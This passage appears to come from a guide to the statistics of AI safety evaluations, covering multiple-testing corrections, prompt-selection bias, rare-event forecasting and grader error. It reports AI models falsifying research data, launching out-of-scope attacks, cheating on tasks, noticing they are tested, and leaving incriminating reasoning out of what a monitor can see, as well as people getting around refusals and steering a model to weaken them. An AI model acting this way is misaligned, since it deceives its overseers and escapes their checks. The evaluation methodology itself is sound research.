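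The FDA's position is right for dangerous capabilities. With ten tests and a 5% target, the argument for relaxing the levels would set each one at 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. At that level, an evaluator could clear a model that was dangerous in one capability and harmless in the other nine almost three times out of four.

### Separate findings

A developer may also make a separate decision about each capability, such as adding cyber safeguards if the cyber test is positive and biological safeguards if the biology test is. Rubin's *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) argues that such findings need no correction for multiple testing. Running nine other tests makes it more likely that at least one of the ten results is wrong, but does not make the cyber result less reliable. Niehaus and colleagues make a similar point about the FDA, which is almost certain to make at least one error across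 all its decisions but would approve almost nothing if it corrected for every test it had ever considered.

This argument works if the developer reports every result and acts on each one separately. But if someone looks through ten results and publicises the one that was significant, they are claiming that the model is dangerous in at least one respect, and the 40% false-alarm rate applies.

### Four corrections on one set of results

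An evaluator tests five capabilities. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or below the threshold, so a small p-value is evidence of danger. The last three columns give the limit that each method sets for the p-value.

| Capability | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Virology | 1.2% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
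| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| AI research | 4.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Persuasion | 30% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Without a correction, the evaluator would flag the first four capabilities.

- The Bonferroni method divides the 5% level by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result. It flags only network attacks. The chance of even one false alarm, called the familywise error rate, is at most 5%.
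- Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 5%/5, then the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It flags network attacks and virology and stops at chemistry. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer capabilities.
- The Simes method tests a single claim, that at least one capability is over its threshold. It multiplies each p-value by 5 and divides it by its rank, which gives 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 5.6% and 30%. The smallest of these, 2%, is the p-value for the claim. The method controls the false-alarm rate for this one claim and does not identify which capability is responsible.
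- The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts with the largest p-value and moves down until it finds one within its limit, which is 5% × rank/5. It then flags that capability and all those with smaller p-values, here the first three. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged capabilities that are false alarms.

Bonferroni and Holm work however the tests are related. The other two need the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways.

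Simes is most useful when several p-values are moderately small. If the p-value for network attacks had been 1.5%, no result would have met the Bonferroni limit, but the Simes p-value would have been 3.5%. A policy might also require a response only if at least two capabilities are over their thresholds. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency* (2021) covers such claims. In the Bonferroni version, the evaluator multiplies the second-smallest p-value by 4, which gives 4.8% and supports the claim. To test whether at least three capabilities are over their thresholds, the evaluator multiplies the third-smallest p-value by 3, which gives 6.3%, too high to support that claim.

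*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared several corrections on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the real effects, but many more of the results it flagged were false alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore a good method for deciding which capabilities to test further, since the next round can weed out the false alarms.

Confidence intervals also need a correction if they are all to contain their true values at once. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák method for samples of fewer than 100. With five intervals, this method gives each an error rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.02%, barely more than Bonferroni's 1%.

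### Corrections for clearing a model

If the null hypothesis were that the model is over the threshold, small p-values would be evidence of safety. With the same five p-values, the evaluator could not rule out all five capabilities, because the largest p-value is 30%. If the developer instead wanted to publish a list of the capabilities it had ruled out, with at most a 5% chance that any entry was wrong, Holm's method would allow two entries. A stricter correction is more cautious in this case.

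When the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, a stricter correction makes it easier to overlook a danger. Vaccaro and colleagues have this case in mind when they warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. They ask researchers to report raw and corrected p-values, effect sizes, and confidence intervals.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose tests aim to show that a capability is absent, propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. A developer who claims that all ten capabilities are below a 1% threshold needs neither correction. Bonferroni would raise the number of clean trials required for each capability from 299 to 528, but the 5% guarantee holds without it. Bonferroni is useful when the developer publishes a separate verdict for each capability. Simes, used alone on tests of this kind, would show only that at least one of the ten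 capabilities is below the threshold.

### One main test

An evaluator can avoid the problem by naming one main test in advance. Hong and colleagues did this in the Active Site trial, where success at each task was a secondary outcome. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without it. This difference is significant on its own (p = 2.5%), but there were four secondary tasks, and a Bonferroni correction for those alone raises the p-value to 10%. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI helped, though it is a good reason to study cell culture again.

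The main test can also use a total score across several tasks. The FDA warns that such a total can mislead if the effect is mostly on its least important part. A model might raise novices' total score on a weapons-planning exercise by helping them brainstorm, without helping with the steps that usually stop them. It might also help greatly with one critical step but make little difference to the total. Hierarchical statistical models also reduce false alarms across many capabilities, but they can also hide a real outlier.

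Niehaus and colleagues suggest choosing a combined test based on the pattern of effects researchers expect. A test of all the effects together is better at detecting small gains across all the capabilities, while a test based on the largest single result is better at detecting a large gain in one. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may need both tests, with the 5% significance level divided between them.

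### OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study

In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported what was then the largest study of whether AI helps people find information about biological threats. The 100 participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

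Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The study used five metrics: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students.

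OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, for every metric, task and group, making 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. If the correction covered all 50 tests, a p-value had to be below 0.1% to count as significant. But "if we only assessed total accuracy, and therefore did not adjust for multiple comparisons", OpenAI wrote in footnote C to the accuracy results, "this difference would be statistically significant".

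OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, and compared the groups with Barnard's exact test. For each success rate that the two groups might share, this test calculates the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value is the largest of these probabilities. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 12%. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise from 4% to 16% with 80% power would take about 75 people per group.

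### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI understated the risk by using the wrong test. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis. He argued that this study was obviously asking from the start whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that a single test of total accuracy would answer that without any correction. Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in the analysis of high scores, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. He added that no study with 25 people per group could show that GPT-4 was harmless, and proposed a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test.

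OpenAI had already made some of these points. It warned that the study could detect only very large effects, because cost, time and the danger of teaching more people about biological threats had limited the number of participants. It also cautioned against relying on statistical significance in this kind of evaluation, since "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". It did not know how large an increase in accuracy would be dangerous.

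Marcus is right about the main question. Fifty corrected tests can show which particular differences are real, but they are poor at detecting a modest improvement across all fifty comparisons. With 25 people per group, a one-sided t-test at the 5% level has about 80% power to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, but at the 0.1% level its power is only about a quarter. Giving up that much power to avoid false positives was a poor choice for a study meant to give early warning.

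But the footnote does not establish that GPT-4 helped. OpenAI's report does not name total accuracy as the main outcome, and if that test was chosen because its result was significant, the threshold for significance should account for the other tests that could have been chosen. Five metrics and two groups give ten possible tests, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for a p-value below 0.5%. The footnote gives no p-value and does not make clear whether "this difference" refers to the experts, the students or both. OpenAI also tested the total number of high scores per person, and that result was not significant, although the effect was moderately large.

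The 1-in-32 argument is even weaker. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent, just as the 22 steps in the Active Site trial were not. Marcus also picked out this pattern after seeing the data. A better check would total each person's scores across the five tasks, then compare the groups by shuffling people between them.

Both sides could have learned more from a confidence interval. If footnote C refers to the experts, and to a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, the standard error of the 0.88-point gain must have been less than about 0.52, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound below about 1.8 points. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" is therefore reasonable only if a gain of 1.8 points out of 10 counts as mild. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that participants who missed an early step got no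 credit for later ones, so someone who knew most of the answer could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

The accuracy results gave some evidence of a small benefit to experts but could not show whether it mattered. The model tested is now several generations old.

### The best of many prompts

Multiple testing can also happen before the official test begins. An evaluator might try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks and report the best score. If the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt, each score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Some scores will be high by luck, and the evaluator picks the highest. Statisticians call the resulting bias the winner's curse. If the scores vary independently, the average bias is approximately:

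| Prompts tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 16 points | 8 points |

Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% with each of 20 prompts, and each prompt is tested on the same 50 tasks. If the scores were independent, the best one would average about 42%, or 21 successes. For a single prompt, 21 successes would be significant evidence that the rate is above a 30% threshold (p = 4.8%), but the chance that at least one of the 20 prompts does that well is about 62%. In practice, the best score usually overstates the true rate by less than this, because scores on the same tasks tend to be correlated.

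Some prompts really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If both the true rates and the errors follow bell curves, the genuine share is on average

variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + squared standard error).

If the prompts' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 37% of the best prompt's lead over the average is real when each prompt is tested on 50 tasks, and about 70% when each is tested on 200. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this idea on systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. It found that gains on the small sets of tasks used for selection exceeded gains on separate tasks by about as much as a noise model of this kind predicts.

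Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's success rate, and the usual exact interval applies. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the new tasks are necessary even if the model's parameters stay fixed and it cannot memorise the first set, because the evaluator used that set to choose the prompt. The same applies to choosing tools, scaffolds or the number of attempts.

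Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for each purpose. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN that uses the tasks more efficiently. It takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits the tasks in half, using one half to weight the prompts and the other to score them, then averages the results. In tests with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, the best observed score was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within about 0.2 points of it.

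That comparison favours SIREN because the reference value used SIREN's own weighting. With the settings in these experiments, a prompt scoring 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. That may be useful for comparing products, but an attacker would use the best prompt, not a mixture. For dangerous capabilities, it is usually better to choose one prompt and then test it on new tasks.

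Selection is more dangerous when a developer chooses the version of a model that looks safest. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints (versions of the model from different points in training), all with a harm rate of 1%, and runs 299 independent trials on each. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of a clean run, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten has one. That is also the false-clearance rate if the developer releases that checkpoint and cites its clean run. Another 299 trials on the chosen checkpoint would bring the rate back down to 5%.

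### When the maximum is the right quantity

An attacker can also try many prompts and tools and keep whichever works best, so an average over all the methods an evaluator tried would understate the danger. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. For such a bound, the estimand is the highest true success rate that any available method can achieve. The highest observed score is a biased estimate of this rate because it partly reflects luck.

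The correction again depends on the claim. To show that at least one method exceeds the threshold, the evaluator should retest the best-performing method on new tasks or correct for the number of methods tried. To show that none of them does, the evaluator can calculate an ordinary 95% upper bound for each method and use the highest. The bound for the truly best method has at least a 95% chance of being above that method's true success rate, and the highest bound is at least as large. For example, if the best of 20 prompts succeeds on 6 of 50 tasks, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that none of the 20 has a true success rate above about 22%. This conclusion covers only the prompts tried, and a better one may exist.

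If an attacker can try every method on the same target and recognise a success, the success rate of the best single method understates the risk. Two prompts that each solve 30% of tasks could together solve up to 60% if they succeed on different tasks. In that case, the evaluator should fix the full set of methods, run all of them on new tasks and count a task as solved if any method solves it. This measures what the attacker could achieve with that set, without the evaluator having to select the best method.

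## Measuring rare undesirable behaviour

A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of showing no misbehaviour in a test of 10,000 conversations. In a million conversations after release, it would misbehave about ten times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users send language models billions of queries a day, so behaviour that nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

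Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 by direct testing takes about 300,000 conversations in which the behaviour never occurs. Researchers have found two methods that need fewer. One uses the queries that came closest to causing the behaviour to forecast how often it would occur across many more queries. The other makes the behaviour common in an altered copy of the model, then uses the results to estimate the rate in the original. Both need a grader to recognise the behaviour, and when the behaviour is rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

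### Forecasting from the most provocative queries

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the long-run share of harmful responses the query's elicitation probability (a narrower use of "elicitation" than in capability testing). Measuring this probability gives much more information than a pass or fail, because a single refusal is consistent with a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

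Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, by generating many responses and counting the harmful ones. If one exact wording can stand for all harmful responses, it is much cheaper to calculate the model's probability of producing that wording, which takes a single pass.
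3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of their rarity. The highest of 1,000 scores has a rarity of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest 1 in 100.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of curve, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line on this scale. The theory does not establish that this type is the right one, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

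Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 1%. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.53, so the score rises by 0.69 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the line gives:

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

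A developer who ran each of these 1,000 queries once would have about a 98% chance of seeing no harmful response. But the forecast for 100,000 queries is that the worst one would produce a harmful response about a third of the time. The same line implies that about 1 query in 540,000 would do so at least half the time.

A developer may care more about the chance that a set of queries, each answered once, produces at least one harmful response. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. It can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

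### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more. They then gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a particular use) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten scores.

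| What they forecast | Average error, top ten scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Substances: highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Substances: share of queries above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Substances: chance of at least one harmful response | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| System prompts: highest probability of the bad answer | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
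| System prompts: share that usually give the bad answer | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The bell curve does badly because ordinary queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. But the better method also makes some very large errors. Its forecasts of the highest probability for the substances were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. The average error was about 50-fold, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The better method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

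Most of the tests on substances used one exact wording as the harmful response, which misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term anywhere in the response. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, but they left out substances that the model discussed readily.

Several things could make a forecast fail:

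- **Too few points.** Ten scores fix the slope of the line poorly. In the example above, a slope 30% too low or too high would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 32% to 17% or 47%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts from many separate samples reduced the 6-fold error in the table to 2.4-fold, but they do not provide an interval for a single forecast.
- **Too long an extrapolation.** Their tests covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, so the line would have to stay straight for twice as many tenfold steps.
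- **A hidden trigger.** If a model misbehaves only when it sees a phrase that occurs in one query in a million, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary queries will give no warning.
- **Different queries.** The method assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test, and attackers can change theirs in response to the model.

Step 2 can also fail in practice because, with 100 responses per query, a probability far below 1% will usually be estimated as zero, and the formula has no score for zero.

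### Sampling from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure such small probabilities for a single query. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with public weights. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness.

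Generating 10,000 responses to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events:

1. Make an unsafe copy of the model. They use activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs, to weaken its tendency to refuse.
2. Generate responses from the copy and grade them.
3. Give each harmful response a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.
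4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of responses, harmful or not.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 0.01% of the time and the copy does so 20% of the time, with every harmful response 2,000 times as likely from the copy. About 100 of the copy's 500 responses will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is

100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.01%,

with a standard error of about 9% of that value. By comparison, 500 responses from the original model would contain nothing harmful 95% of the time.

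Real weights are much less even, because steering makes some harmful responses far more likely than others. A few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. The evaluator can check for this by calculating (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted harmful responses that would give as much information. If one response has half the total weight, this number is at most 4. To keep the weights more even, Angell and colleagues blend the copy's next-word probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model partway through a response.

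The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. The method also worked for made-up facts and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The gain was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

But the 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to check estimates for the rarest behaviour. If the probability of a harmful response is 0.01%, they contain one on average, and observing one gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.0003% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 responses was harmful. The comparison cannot check some of their estimates, which are below one in a million.

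### From one query to many

An estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful responses. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

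They therefore used the full set of 7,725 reworded queries to predict risk across queries, randomly assigning 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If a share F of evaluation queries have a harm probability at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that limit is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions closely matched the results in the simulated deployment.

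This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. With 25 versions of every request and a random split of the individual versions, almost every "new" query would have had a reworded version in the evaluation set. A harder test would put all versions of a request on the same side of the split.

Importance sampling will usually give too low an estimate if the original model has a type of harmful response that the copy almost never produces. There may be no obvious sign of this error, because the importance weights in the sample can still look even. Sampling a few thousand responses directly from the original model can reveal the problem only if the missing type is fairly common. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on most commercial models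 without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. In long agent runs, each importance weight is a product over many more words and could vary much more.

Grading mistakes are especially damaging here. In the earlier example, the copy refuses in about 80% of its responses and the original in 99.99%, so a refusal has an average weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 responses, the mistake adds about 1.25/500, or 0.25%, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate of 0.01%.

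Developers can also search for queries that trigger a behaviour, which helps them fix it. But finding one failure does not show how often the behaviour occurs, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions.

### When wrong flags outnumber real cases

Nobody can read 100,000 conversations by hand, so evaluators usually have another AI model grade them. Two numbers describe how well it does this. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean responses that it passes. The measured rate is

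measured rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. The grader then flags about 1.1% of all responses (0.09% correctly and 0.999% wrongly). This is about 11 times the true rate, and only about one in 12 flagged responses is harmful.

Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

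harm rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller group of responses that people have also labelled. The standard error of the corrected rate then has three sources:

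√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + h² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1).

Here f is the measured rate in n test responses, h is the corrected harm rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and harmful responses in the calibration set.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the grader flags 1,089 of 100,000 conversations. In the calibration set, it wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 clean conversations and correctly flags 180 of 200 harmful ones. The corrected rate is (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate. But its standard error is 0.36 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.8%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 1,000 clean calibration conversations, so testing another million conversations would hardly reduce it. An evaluator who ignored grading error would report an interval of 1.03% to 1.15%, which is narrow but excludes the true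 rate.

Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary results to each count, as the Agresti–Coull interval does, to improve coverage in small samples. In 10,000 simulations with a grader that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that didn't correct for the grader's errors almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The correction stays valid even if harmful responses are more common in the calibration set than in the test. This is essential for rare behaviour, because a random calibration set would contain hardly any harmful responses.

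However, the people who label the calibration set could label test responses directly instead. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that even a grader with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives a more precise result than direct human labelling only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. For rarer behaviour, it is better to use the grader to choose which responses people read.

### Uncertainty about the grader

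*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows another way to carry grading error into the interval. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Against human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the interval, they repeated these steps 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results:

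1. Draw papers at random with replacement and calculate the measured rate.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration counts.
3. Apply the correction.

This also accounts for clustering, because all the pairs from a paper stay together. However, if the grader makes no mistakes in the calibration set, every repetition uses a specificity of 100%, even though a grader that wrongly flags up to 3% of clean cases could still get a perfect score on 94 of them. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing the specificity from a Beta distribution instead.

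A grader calibration based on one model's answers may not be valid for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used a shared calibration to compare two models on these questions, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

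When behaviour is rare, even a tiny difference in the grader's specificity between models can distort the comparison. If specificity is 99% for an old model and 98.9% for a new one, a shared calibration makes the new model's harm rate look about 0.11 percentage points higher, which is more than the true rate in the earlier example. Fiedler recommends labelling some responses from each model and checking whether the grader's quality differs between them. But a calibration set of ordinary size could not detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in specificity.

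### Two-stage grading

In two-stage grading, an AI grader screens every conversation, and people then review all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. The estimated harm rate is

(confirmed flags + unflagged conversations × harmful share of the sample) / all conversations.

In the example with 100,000 conversations, people would review the 1,089 flags and confirm 90 as harmful. If they also read 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged conversations and found nothing harmful, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 99, are harmful. The total would then be between 90 and 189, or 0.09% to 0.19% of the 100,000 conversations. Using the same 4,089 human reviews to calibrate the grader would give an interval of 0 to about 0.5%. To generalise to future conversations, the evaluator would also need to allow for sampling error in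 the 90 confirmed cases, which is about 0.02 percentage points either way.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many harmful conversations the grader missed. A single one among the 3,000 would add 33 to the estimated total. If the grader gives each conversation a suspicion score, the evaluator can sample more heavily from those just below the cut-off and weight the results accordingly. This narrows the interval if most of the missed cases scored just below the cut-off. The evaluator still needs to check some low-scoring conversations at random, because the grader might give low scores to conversations in which the model hides its misbehaviour well.

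All of these calculations treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether AI programming agents cheat, compared AI graders with human review, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. The AI graders were very good at detecting unambiguous cheating. When a case is ambiguous, such as when an agent takes a shortcut that its instructions did not clearly forbid, two people should judge it independently, and the evaluator should report how often they disagree.

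### Serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes counts for several rare behaviours. For the largest test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It removed the final turn of each conversation, had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one, and used another model to simulate software tools' responses. An AI monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

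OpenAI has checked forecasts of this kind against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were right about whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of the cases where the rate changed by at least half.

The system card also reports tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. The exact intervals below are calculated from the published counts, assuming the trials are independent.

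| Behaviour | Model | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above in coding tasks (OpenAI) | Astra | 34 of 54,218 | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 | 0.106% to 0.169% |
| Falsifying data in simulated research (Apollo) | Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 27% to 46% |
| Same task, with the harm of false data explained (Apollo) | Astra | 0 of 20,000 | 0 to 0.018% |
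| Out-of-scope attacks, internet access not mentioned (AISI) | Astra | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
| Same task, with internet access more explicitly forbidden (AISI) | Astra | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

In the coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70% fewer, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A paired analysis would be better, but it requires knowing how many tasks produced flags for both models. Level-4 flags indicate a broader misaligned plan. Neither model had any, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such flags is about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

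The intervals do not account for the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor wrongly flagged just 0.03% of clean tasks, about 16 of Astra's 34 flags would be false. People could identify false flags by reviewing all 34, but missed cases are a harder problem. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only half of Astra's. The corrected counts would be about 81 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68 for Astra, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

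Apollo doubted that its low rates were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model's reasoning often included references to being tested. Rates can also depend heavily on the instructions. In the AISI results, a more explicit rule reduced the attacks about 30-fold. To forecast the rate in real use, a developer would need to know how often users state such rules.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures for cheating on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If the 0.8% came from 250 independent runs, the 95% interval would be 0.1% to 2.9%, and with 2,500 runs it would be 0.5% to 1.2%. But a model could also average 0.8% by cheating 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In that case, testing new scenarios would be more useful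 than doing more runs of the same ones.

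## From a test result to a decision about the threshold

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which results count as clearance, as well as a rate and its interval. Two evaluators with the same data can reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules, and dangerous models pass much more often under some rules than under others.

### Three rules for the same 20 tasks

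Take again the policy that calls for stronger safeguards at a success rate of 50% or more, and the evaluator who runs a model once on each of 20 independent tasks. The evaluator might clear the model if:

- it scores below 50%, which means 9 or fewer successes
- the exact test rules out a rate of 50%, which means 5 or fewer
- its score is not significantly above 50%, which means 14 or fewer.

The table gives the probability of clearance under each rule.

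| True success rate | Clear at 9 or fewer | Clear at 5 or fewer | Clear at 14 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.7% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 35% | 88% | 25% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 41% | 2% | 98% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.2% | 87% |
| 70% | 2% | almost 0 | 58% |

Comparing the score directly with the threshold clears a model with a true rate of 60% about 13% of the time. Requiring 5 or fewer successes almost never clears such a model, but it passes a model with a true rate of 35% only 25% of the time, compared with 88% under the direct comparison. An evaluator who treats "no significant evidence that the model exceeds the threshold" as clearance is allowing up to 14 successes, perhaps without realising it. A model with a true rate of 70% would then pass more often than not.

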